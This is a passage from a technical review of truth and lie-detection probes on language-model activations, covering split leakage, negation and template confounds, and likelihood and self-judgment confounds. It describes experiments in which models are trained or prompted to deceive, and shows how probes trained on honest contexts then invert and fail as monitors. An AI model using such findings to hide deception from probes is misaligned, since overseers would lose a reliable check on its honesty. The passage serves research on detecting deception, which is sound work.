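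The result doesn't carry over directly to truth probes. Levy and colleagues showed that a linear classifier on two separate word vectors has no term for how the words relate, which is also why separate weights for cities and countries can't sort the Paris and Tokyo statements. But a language model has processed both names together by the full stop, so the activation there can contain the result of matching them. The result is still a reason to include false statements made of familiar parts, like (banana, animal), in the test data. The city dataset does this with statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China".

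### The same fact under another description

A researcher who wants to remove shared names has to decide when two names count as the same. "Mumbai" and "Bombay" are different strings, but a language model that knows both probably gives them similar activations, so an offset learned for one would partly apply to the other. A text-only classifier would treat them as unrelated, so it could understate how much the probe gains from the overlap.

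Words that are only similar can have the same effect. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) suggests that word-relation classifiers memorize regions of the vector space instead of exact words. A classifier trained on "device" could then recognize "appliance" as another category word. Some later work at least accounts for grammatical forms. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) keeps "leg" and "legs" on the same side of the split.

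Exact string matching can miss a large share of equivalent names. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers from language models to each of about 1,700 factual questions. By their estimate, exact matching found only 19 percent of the correct answers about manufacturers, 20 percent about spouses, 35 percent about authors and 40 percent about record labels. Sampled answers vary more than names in a curated dataset, so these figures illustrate the risk for truth probes but do not estimate its size.

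*IRC-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can identify an entity from a personal reminiscence that leaves out its name. A search for known aliases flagged 25 of 25,161 passages (0.10 percent) for giving the name away. GPT-4o judged a sample of 500 and flagged 34 (6.8 percent) as possible leaks. It applied broader criteria than the alias search, so missed aliases account for only part of the difference.

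Even with consistent names, one fact can appear in several statements. "Paris is a French city" paraphrases "The city of Paris is in France" and has the same label, so a probe that memorized one would do better on the other. A split by subject would keep these two together, because both are about Paris. But it could still separate "Umberto I of Italy was married to Margherita of Savoy" from the reverse statement, whose subject is Margherita. To prevent this in their questions about spouses, Gekhman and colleagues ensured that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa.

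The number comparisons contain a reversal of this kind for every item. Marks and Tegmark used the 45 numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine that are not multiples of ten. These form 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs, exactly the number of statements in the "larger than" dataset. Each comparison therefore appears in both directions with opposite labels, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one". Memorizing which two numbers go with "false" would give the wrong answer on the reversed statement. Adding the "smaller than" dataset also repeats each fact with the same label, as in "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four" and "Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one".

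Datasets that look separate can also overlap. Marks and Tegmark built their "and" and "or" statements from city statements. If a probe is trained on single city statements and tested on these combinations, the sentence structure is new but many of the facts are the same, so success is weak evidence that the probe works on new facts. Negated statements also repeat the city and country but reverse the label, so a probe that has memorised city–country pairs will systematically misclassify them.

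### How large the effect is

No published study seems to have directly measured how much entity leakage changes truth probes' scores on statements. A study could do this by training the same kind of probe on the same amount of data, with and without names shared between the training and test sets, and comparing the scores.

The closest measurement is for probes that predict whether a model answered a question correctly. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) used ScientistQA, which asks a model to choose between two people using clues and has several questions about each person. They tested a small neural network that reads activations from a middle layer, and their own detector, which removes influential keywords from the question and measures how the model's preference changes. They scored both methods with all questions about a person on one side of the split, and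 again with questions split at random. The "known" questions are those where a separate check indicated that the model had the relevant knowledge.

| Model | Questions | Probe AUROC, grouped by person | Probe AUROC, random | Keyword detector, grouped by person | Keyword detector, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Known | 0.765 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Llama | All | 0.626 | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
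| Mistral | Known | 0.681 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Mistral | All | 0.585 | 0.788 | 0.739 | 0.789 |
| Qwen | Known | 0.713 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.887 |
| Qwen | All | 0.565 | 0.783 | 0.720 | 0.768 |

The random split raised the probe's AUROC by 0.14 to 0.22 and the keyword detector's by at most 0.05. On the full set of questions for Qwen, the probe's score looked fairly good on the random split but was not far above chance for people absent from its training data.

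Shared names may not account for the whole increase, and Tong and colleagues say only that the pattern is compatible with inflation from entity overlap. The grouped scores come from five-fold cross-validation and the random ones from separate held-out sets. Questions about one person also share facts and wording. The increase is unlikely to come from more training data, because the random split gave the probe 70 percent of the questions and five-fold cross-validation normally uses 80 percent. The probe scores for Llama also differ somewhat between the paper's text and its table. On known questions, the grouped score is 0.730 in the text and 0.765 in the table. On all questions, the grouped score is 0.646 in the text and 0.626 in the table, and the random score is 0.810 in the text and 0.808 in the table.

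The increase also cannot be used to correct truth probe results, because the effect of memorizing names depends on how the labels are distributed. A model probably answers questions about some people more reliably than questions about others. This skews the labels for each person, as with the eight true and two false statements, so memorizing the name helps. In the city dataset, memorizing the name hurts because each name has one true and one false statement.

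### Telling memory from knowledge

A probe may be more accurate on statements about Paris than on statements about Bissau because the language model encodes more information about Paris. That would be a real difference in the activations, but it can look like leakage if famous places also appear more often in the probe's training data.

One way to separate the two would be to train a probe on statements about half of the cities, test it on new statements about all of them, and then repeat with the halves swapped. Every city would be tested both as a familiar name and as a new one, and any difference in the probe's score between the two would show what it had stored about names. If the probe also did better on famous cities that were absent from its training data, stored names could not be the reason, but the model's knowledge might be. The experiment could also be repeated on a scrambled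 network, where stored names could still affect the score but knowledge of geography could not.

Comparing scores within a name removes part of the problem without a new split. Suppose that a probe's score for a statement is the sum of an offset for the city, an offset for the country, and a term m for how well the two match. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" share the city's offset, so it has no effect on which scores higher. The countries' offsets still do. To cancel both kinds, one can use all four combinations of two cities and two countries:

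[score(Paris, France) + score(Tokyo, Japan)] − [score(Paris, Japan) + score(Tokyo, France)]

Each city and each country appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the match terms remain. A probe that had stored only separate names would give exactly 0, whatever names were in its training data. A positive value would show that the score depends on the match. That dependence could still come from memorized pairs, if the training set contained them, or from "Paris" and "France" often occurring together.

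For each question, Gekhman and colleagues paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. When they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58 bus, their probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, while the model's own probability of generating each answer ranked only three correctly. An offset for "Volvo B58" cannot explain the probe's success, because every answer was to the same question. An offset for an answer could contribute, because the filters the paper describes removed repeated questions and reversed spouse facts but would not stop the same manufacturer or record label from being an answer in both training and testing.

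Memorised names are unlikely to help when the test dataset covers an unrelated topic. Garg trained a text-only classifier on city statements and their negations and tested it on negated statements about Spanish words, where its accuracy was 0.50. Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 0.96 to 0.99 with the same training and test data, a result that offsets for cities and countries cannot produce.

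## Templates, negation and reversed relations

A probe can fail on a new sentence template even when every name in the test set appeared in training. Templates cause two separate problems. If one template holds mostly true statements and another mostly false ones, the template itself may predict the label, which inflates scores. Even when the labels are balanced within every template, the probe may have learned a direction that runs from false to true in one template and from true to false in another. This reversal goes unnoticed until someone tests the probe on a new template, where accuracy can fall to almost zero.

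### When the template predicts the label

Suppose a researcher combines two equally large sets of statements. In "X is the capital of Y", 80 percent of the statements are true, and in "X was born in Y", 20 percent are. A probe that only recognizes the template can classify every capital statement as true and every birthplace statement as false, and reach 80 percent accuracy on a random split. Within either template its AUROC is 0.5, because all the statements get the same score. Computing AUROC separately for each template therefore exposes the shortcut, and making half of the statements in each template true removes it.

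Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found probes that had learned the template instead of truth. They were testing contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. The probe is trained on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat" to give the two statements probabilities that add up to 1, with one of them close to 0. A perfect truth probe would meet both conditions, but so would a probe that gives 1 to every statement without "not" and 0 to every statement with it. At the last layer of LLaMA-30B, the probe's output averaged 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 0.552. The probe still separated the two templates even though the researchers had rescaled the activations of each group to hide the difference between them.

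A probe can also succeed just by recognizing the prompt if correct and incorrect answers have different prompts. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published lie-detection probes on 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character.

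### When "not" reverses the answer

Balanced templates don't prevent the other problem, as four statements about Paris show.

| Statement | Do the names match? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | No | No |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | Yes | No |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | No | Yes |

A statement in the "is in" template, such as "Paris is in France", is true exactly when the city and country match, so a probe trained on the template can classify statements equally well by detecting the match or by detecting truth. Inserting "not" reverses the truth of the statement but leaves the match unchanged, so a probe that relies on the match will get every negated statement wrong.

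Text probability behaves in much the same way. Marks and Tegmark found that the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement has a correlation with truth of 0.85 for city statements and −0.63 for their negations. For statements about Spanish words, negation changes the correlation from 0.95 to −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country.

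Levinstein and Herrmann reported the failure on negations in 2023, when they retested Azaria and Mitchell's method. They trained small neural networks on LLaMA-30B's activations for affirmative statements about six topics, then tested the networks on affirmative and negated statements about a seventh topic. In a second round, they added the affirmative statements about the test topic to the training data, along with negated statements about one other topic.

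| Test topic | Layer | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Accuracy, negated, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Last | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| Scientific facts | Fourth from last | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Scientific facts | Eighth from last | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |
| Companies | Last | 0.722 | 0.555 | 0.567 |
| Companies | Fourth from last | 0.766 | 0.460 | 0.629 |
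| Companies | Eighth from last | 0.742 | 0.431 | 0.596 |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some other property that correlated with truth in the training data. One of their candidates was "true and contains no negation". A probe for that property would call every negated statement false, and its accuracy would be about 0.5 because about half of the negated statements are true. Five of the six first-round scores are below 0.5, and two are as low as 0.373, so the probes were probably relying in part on something whose correlation with truth reverses under negation, such as association.

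### A general direction and a polarity-dependent one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an account of the failure that has shaped most later work. They took statements about six topics, each in an affirmative and a negated version, and modeled the activations at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is the polarity (+1 for affirmative, −1 for negated), and μ is the average activation for that topic and polarity. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, pointing from false to true in both polarities. The vector t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. For the Paris statements, τ·p is +1 exactly when the names match, so t_P represents whether the statement would be true with the "not" removed.

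Moving from the average false statement to the average true one adds 2(t_G + t_P) in the affirmative template and 2(t_G − t_P) in the negated one. A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore has weights proportional to t_G + t_P. With those weights, the average score of true negated statements minus that of false ones is

(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The cross terms cancel, so the result depends only on which vector is longer. On average, the probe ranks true negated statements above false ones if t_G is longer, ranks them below false ones if t_P is longer, and cannot separate the two groups if the vectors are equally long.

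This fits the inverted scores on negations in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the recovery after them. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each direction explained. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.38 for t_P and 0.1 for t_G. At layer 12 both were about 0.33, and in the middle layers t_G explained the larger share. They therefore think that the two-direction structure at layer 12 is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they aligned.

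A layer can contain information about the truth of negated statements even when a probe's scores for them are inverted. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, wrote each fact in all four forms and tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts outside the training set. The direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. At the same layer, the general direction, proportional to the sum of the affirmative and negated truth directions, reached 0.954 on negated statements. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six base models, trained only to predict text, and the assistants developed from them. Probes recovered the truth of statements with and without "not" almost perfectly in every model, although several base models made little use of that information in their own answers.

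The method also works on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G to city statements, Spanish translations and the negations of both. It reports an AUROC of 1.0 within each polarity, and between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 held-out statements in 15 versions of the model, most of them fine-tuned on other material.

Polarity doesn't explain every reversal. Bürger and colleagues found that number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separate along t_G but not along t_P, as if they were neither affirmative nor negated. Yet in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". These results come from different models, but the contrast suggests that another feature, perhaps whether the first number is larger, can reverse its relation to truth between the two templates.

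### Four transfer tests and their floors

Garg trained text-only classifiers on the same source datasets as Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes and tested them on the same targets, to find out how much of the probes' transfer could be due to wording. All scores are accuracies, and chance is 0.50.

| Training data | Test data | Floor (95% interval) | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
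| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 (0.44–0.55) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 (0.45–0.55) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 (0.32–0.37) | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.07 | 0.55 |

A floor is the score of a classifier fitted to the source data, so it falls below chance if the cues the classifier learned there predict the opposite label in the target data. Reversing the classifier's answers would fix this, but knowing to do so requires labels from the new template. When the floor is below chance, Garg compares the raw scores instead of calculating the share of headroom recovered.

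The floor of 0.00 follows from the number rule. For "Seventy-four is smaller than sixty-one", subtracting the second number from the first gives 13, so a classifier trained on "larger than" wrongly labels the statement "true". It gets every other "smaller than" statement wrong for the same reason.

The floor of 0.35 comes from memorized city–country pairs, which give wrong answers once "not" reverses the labels. Garg's procedure selected a classifier that used small decision trees, which can store such pairs. A linear text-only classifier cannot store them, and it stayed near chance, at 0.47.

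The first comparison is good evidence against a wording shortcut but weaker evidence against a plausibility shortcut, since true translations are also much more probable than false ones. The second comparison is stronger evidence against a plausibility shortcut because the true statements among negated translations are the improbable ones, so a probe that had learned to favor probable text would have scored well below chance. A linear probe also could not have succeeded by adding a score for association to a score for "not". No such sum classifies all four Paris statements correctly, for the same reason that separate weights fail on cities and countries. The model must have already combined association and negation in its activations.

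In the cities-to-negations test, the 13B probe scored 0.75, far above the floor, so some of what its direction encodes carries over to negated statements. The 70B probe scored 0.37, at the top of the floor's interval. This doesn't prove that the probe had memorized pairs, because a large association component would also lower its score. The 70B result is also an exception to Marks and Tegmark's general finding that probes transfer better in larger models.

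On "smaller than", the 13B probe did almost as badly as the text-only classifier, which is consistent with a direction that mainly encodes how the two numbers compare. The 70B probe did not show the inversion, but at 0.55 it was barely better than guessing. Training on "larger than" did not enable the probe to judge "smaller than" in either model.

### Training on statements and their opposites

Both of the successful probes in Garg's comparisons learned from statements and their opposites. The equation shows why this helps. Suppose that a share q of the training statements are affirmative, that half of each kind are true, and that the researcher has subtracted each kind's average activation. The mass-mean direction is then

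w = 2[t_G + (2q − 1)·t_P]

If half of the statements are affirmative, q is 0.5 and t_P drops out. If only a few are negated, most of it remains. When the test topic was scientific facts, the probes in Levinstein and Herrmann's second round trained on about 16,000 affirmative statements and 550 negated ones. The factor 2q − 1 would be about 0.93, so the negations would have removed only about 7 percent of the t_P component. Their probes were neural networks, not mass-mean probes, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it makes the small improvement less surprising. The second round also added the affirmative twin of each test statement, and memorizing those twins would have lowered the score.

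Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the original city statements in training raised average accuracy on other datasets, mostly through better results on negated Spanish translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, even though most of the test statements did not resemble number comparisons. This suggests that training on opposites not only teaches a probe about the word "not" but also reduces the influence of other features whose relation to truth reverses between the two training sets.

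Probes that classified statements better did not always have a stronger effect on the model's answers. In Marks and Tegmark's intervention on false Spanish statements, adding negated city statements to the probe's training data raised the mass-mean direction's effect on LLaMA-2-13B from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26. In the 70B model, the same addition lowered it only from 0.67 to 0.66. Marks and Tegmark found the result surprising and did not explain it.

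Using opposites cancels only the features whose relation to truth reverses between the chosen sets, so the "general" direction t_G might itself combine several features that all agree with truth in the training data. For example, a feature might agree with truth in English and disagree with it in French. This difference would not show up in English affirmative and negated statements, and the fitted t_G could include the feature. The probe would then lose accuracy in French, or even label true statements false and false statements true.

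The best evidence against a fragile mixture is that t_G works on material unlike its training data, including new topics and sentence structures. This does not rule it out, since no experiment covers every possible change. Bürger and colleagues accept that other statement types may reveal further structure. They also found that true and false city statements remained separable after they removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, and they attribute this to topic-specific features.

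*The Truth Was Never Gone* provides a real example, in which the role a model is instructed to take corresponds to polarity in Bürger's equation and the answer prescribed by the context corresponds to t_P. Separating the prescribed answer from the true one requires contexts that call for a false answer, because adding negated statements does not separate them.

A general truth direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lying in Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of about 0.28 on several other types of truth, but a probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them.

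### Joining statements and counting

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, asked whether the negation failure comes from the probes or from the language models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on negations of the same statements. The base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics. Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, Llama-3.1-70B on five, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on all six. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

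The trend is plausible, but the test counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a topic with 0.51 would have counted. The choice of layer may also explain some of the differences. Bao and colleagues used one layer for each model, layers 12 and 13 for the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. These layers are close to the point where Poulis and colleagues found t_P and t_G equally strong, and a probe from a later layer might have scored above 0.5 on more topics.

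Statements joined by "and" or "or" pose a different problem, because the model has to combine two facts. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative and negated statements in Llama-3.1-8B and got AUROCs above 0.5 on joined statements for every topic. The results were better for "and" than for "or" on three of the six topics. Bürger and colleagues report that their own method, which uses t_G, averaged 75.1 percent accuracy on joined statements, compared with 70.2 percent for logistic regression.

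Scores of 70 to 75 percent are not evidence that a probe detects the truth of the whole sentence, because a probe that reads only one component of an "and" statement can score 79 percent. Researchers usually make each component true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that half of the "and" statements are true. A probe that reads only the second component is then correct when both components are true, which happens 50 percent of the time, and when the second is false, which happens 29 percent of the time. The comparison with Bürger's averages is inexact because they also cover "or" statements and a badly placed cut-off may have lowered them.

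A truth probe can transfer poorly even between templates with almost the same wording. Poulis and colleagues wrote counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on these five-city lists had an AUROC of 0.82 on them, while a probe trained on two-city lists had only 0.57. A model can judge a two-city list by checking each city, without keeping a count, so it may use different computations for similar templates.

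### Instructions around the statement

The text around a statement can also change a probe's direction and accuracy. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements inside a question, such as "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:". Probes trained on the two formats had almost perpendicular directions in early and middle layers for simple city statements, their negations and pairs joined by "and". Probes trained on plain city statements or their negations also lost much of their accuracy on the question format at some layers. The question format ends in a colon instead of a full stop, but replacing the colon with a full stop gave consistent results. Different wordings of the instruction produced similar directions, so asking for a judgment seems to matter more than the exact words.

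Instructions sometimes improved transfer. Without them, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three kinds of city statement at layer 25, and a probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly. With instructions, the one-step probe averaged 1.0 and the two-step probe averaged 0.96. This may be because the instructions make the model represent correctness more similarly across tasks.

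Changing the format doesn't always affect the direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain text to statements inside a chat template, the formatting that marks the turns of a conversation. The probe came close to the best score available in that format, about 0.98. Only the offset changed, so all the scores moved up or down together. This can ruin accuracy at a fixed cut-off but leaves AUROC unchanged. The direction may have kept working because a chat template, unlike the question used by Poulis and colleagues, doesn't require the model to judge anything.

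Length and position also matter. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

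## Properties that coincide with truth in the training data

Garg's text-only classifier did no better than chance on the city statements, so a probe that scores well on them must be using something that the language model computed, though it need not be truth. After "The city of Paris is in", the model gives "France" a high probability and "Japan" a low one, so a probe that tracks how likely the text is can classify both statements correctly. A classifier that only has words and character sequences can't work out that likelihood, so it can't reveal whether a probe relies on it. The same is true of other properties that a model may compute, such as whether a reply follows instructions.

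### Likely text and true text

To check whether their probes merely tracked likelihood, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of text that was mostly neither true nor false, such as an unfinished sentence from a market report on sweaters. LLaMA-13B generated 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. They trained probes to separate the likely endings from the unlikely ones, then tested the probes on true and false statements.

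These probes were accurate on the Spanish translations, where likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95. They did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where likelier statements tend to be false, such as the negated translations. The probes trained on city statements and their negations did not fail in this way. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models linearly represent something relevant to truth beyond plausibility.

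That conclusion is well supported, but it doesn't clear probes trained only on affirmative city statements, where likelihood and truth mostly agree.

Intervening on a model has the same weakness as a test score when two properties coincide in the statements used. Marks and Tegmark added the mass-mean direction for likely text to the activations of false Spanish statements. It scored 0.70 in LLaMA-2-13B, compared with 0.77 for the direction from city statements, and 0.68 in the 70B model, compared with 0.58. It was less effective at making the models call true statements false, with scores of 0.54 and 0.27, compared with 0.90 and 0.89 for the city direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the 0.95 correlation may explain why the likelihood direction worked so well.

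Truth probes may also track common belief, since Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports some evidence against this: a probe separating claims people believed in a past era from claims that counted as false in that era was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. The paper still acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

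### One probe with two names

A property can coincide with truth in every training example. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu considers probes trained only in contexts where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, so the true answer is always the answer that the context prescribes. Training one probe to predict the true answer and another to predict the prescribed answer therefore uses the same activations and labels, and produces the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

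The difference appears in contexts that call for a false answer. If there are only two possible answers, the true one and the prescribed one are now always opposites. Reversing all the labels changes an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so for the same probe on the same items,

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

A probe that scores 0.1 for truth therefore scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer. The 0.1 is expected if the probe tracks the prescribed answer, so it does not by itself show that the model has hidden or lost the truth. The equation follows from the labels alone. Jayabahu confirmed it in 751 measurements, which checks the code but adds no evidence about the models.

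Jayabahu studied the ambiguity in a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt assigns new letters and meanings on every trial, so the prescribed answer isn't tied to one letter. The probe predicts the secret bit from the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, so it decodes a value given in the context rather than the truth of a complete statement.

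In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals a false answer on every evaluated trial. Across three training runs of the model, final-layer probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, which means they ranked the true bit almost perfectly backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the true bit was still linearly recoverable.

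The probe trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as much training data, roughly 700 examples compared with 350 for the other probe. Jayabahu did not compare them with equal amounts of data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. More ally trials could have changed the fitted weights, but they could not have resolved the ambiguity between the labels. Training on both kinds of trial also requires labeled examples of deception, which may not be available for a model that has never been caught lying.

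A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may only be detecting a retained copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore wrote a version in which the model has to infer the bit from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas it had reached 1.000 by layer 4 when the prompt stated the bit. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model learned to deceive rivals reliably in this version, so it does not reproduce the main result. In a repeat of the Gemma experiment, the model lied on about 55 percent of rival trials, and the probe trained on ally trials fell only to 0.374 at layer 40.

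Probes trained with identical labels do not always invert on rival trials. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B models that had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained on ally trials had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. In another experiment, Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using several wordings of the instruction. Two probes had perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials with one of these wordings. On rival trials with that wording, the probe trained on it had an AUROC of 0.080, while the probe trained on a different wording had an AUROC of 0.986.

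### Feature strength

When two features coincide in the training data, the probe tends to rely on the one that changes the activations more. Similarly, a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements follows the longer of Bürger's two directions on negated ones. Suppose truth adds the vector t to the activation of a true statement and −t to that of a false one, and another property adds f or −f in the same way. If the two always agree in training, then on statements where they disagree, the probe ranks true statements above false ones if t is longer and false above true if f is longer. The squared length of a feature's vector can measure its strength, so a property that moves activations twice as far as truth does is four times as strong.

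Exceptions in the training data reduce the influence of the other property. If its correlation with truth is r, the probe's weights are proportional to t + r·f. When t and f are perpendicular, a true statement that lacks the property scores |t|² − r|f|². If half of the statements are true and the property disagrees with truth in 10 percent of both the true and the false ones, r is 0.8, and the probe inverts only if |f|² is more than 1.25 times |t|². If the property disagrees with truth half the time, r is 0 and the weights don't depend on f.

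The same reasoning fits the results for likely text. A probe trained on that dataset has weights along the likelihood vector f, so whether it ranks true statements above false ones depends on the sign of the correlation between likelihood and truth. A probe trained on city statements, where the correlation is 0.85, has weights proportional to t + 0.85f. On negated city statements the correlation is −0.63, so the average gap between true and false scores is proportional to |t|² − 0.54|f|². If likelihood were the only other feature and had the same effect in both datasets, |f|² would have to be nearly twice |t|² to reverse the ranking.

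Logistic regression has a similar tendency, for a different reason. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the usual form of the method, which penalizes large weights. A feature with a wide range of values can separate the labels with a small weight, so relying on it incurs a smaller penalty. Suppose truth takes the values 1 and −1, another feature takes the values 5 and −5, and the two always agree in the training data. The smallest weights that give every true statement a score of at least 1 and every false statement a score of at most −1 are 1/26 for truth and 5/26 for the other feature. A true statement then scores 1, of which truth contributes 1/26 and the other feature 25/26. If the features disagree, a true statement scores 1/26 − 25/26, or about −0.92.

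Holstege and colleagues propose whitening the activations before fitting the probe, so that every direction has the same variance. In one simulation, a misleading feature was five times as large as the useful one and matched the label in 90 percent of the training items. They then tested the classifiers on data where the misleading feature was unrelated to the label. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than training items. Without whitening, the classifier relied much more on the misleading feature.

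Whitening can't help if two features match exactly on every training item, because nothing in the data favors one over the other. Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on general benchmarks for misleading correlations, not on truth probes, which often have more dimensions than there are training statements.

If other properties are easier to compute than truth, they may account for more of the variation in a model's activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports this pattern in neural networks trained to compute an easy feature and a harder one. Training the networks on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, attribute part of the remaining gap to the way networks can spread a nonlinear feature across more dimensions.

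Likelihood might have a similar advantage in language models, since they are trained from the start to predict likely text. That is an extrapolation from networks trained on artificial tasks, and the balance could also vary between layers. In the main Gemma experiment on the game with allies and rivals, the probes trained on ally trials ranked the true bit correctly at earlier layers and inverted the ranking only at later ones. This would be expected if the prescribed answer is represented more strongly as the model prepares its output.

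### The model's own judgment

A model usually judges correct answers to be correct, so a probe trained on correctness labels could be tracking the model's judgment instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where the model's judgment was wrong. Four models of up to 14 billion parameters answered each question, about either math or film actors, eight times. When a model gave both correct and incorrect answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model, in a separate prompt, whether it believed each answer. Lu kept only the pairs where the model was confident about both judgments.

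Lu trained mass-mean probes on correctness in one subject and tested them in the other, using correct answers that the model rejected and incorrect answers that it endorsed. The probes tended to rank the incorrect answers above the correct ones, with AUROCs for this ranking between 0.567 and 0.874 in all eight combinations of model and subject. Lu also estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgment. The self-judgment direction transferred better than the correctness direction, even after adjustments for the likelihood and length of the answers.

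This is a severe test because it selects only the answers that the model misjudges. If the model lacks the relevant fact, its activations may contain nothing that would help a probe do better. Whether the result counts as a failure depends on the probe's purpose. A probe that follows the model's judgment could be useful for catching statements that the model judges false, but it would miss cases where that judgment is wrong.

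### Three tests that oppose truth to another property

von Klinski and colleagues built test sets in which a probe that tracks a particular property other than truth will rank false answers above true ones. They define truth by what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and use only questions that it answers correctly in that role. In each test, they insert both a true and a false answer as the model's reply.

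- **Likelihood (200 answers).** The model sees a quiz in which false answers earn points, along with many earlier rounds that mostly have false answers. For every question in the test, the next false answer is likelier than the true one.
- **Persona belief (200 answers).** The system prompt tells the model to play someone with a false private belief. Nora, for example, thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora, so neither answer breaks an instruction.
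- **Instruction compliance (400 answers).** The system prompt requires an answer in a certain format, and only the false answer follows it. If the prompt asks for square brackets, the choices for 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]". Other items require parentheses, so the type of bracket doesn't reveal the label.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. It has nine rows for the eight earlier probes because the researchers tested one in two versions. The last column is for true and false answers that appear under the same character prompt, such as one for a conspiracy theorist.

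| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Same character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
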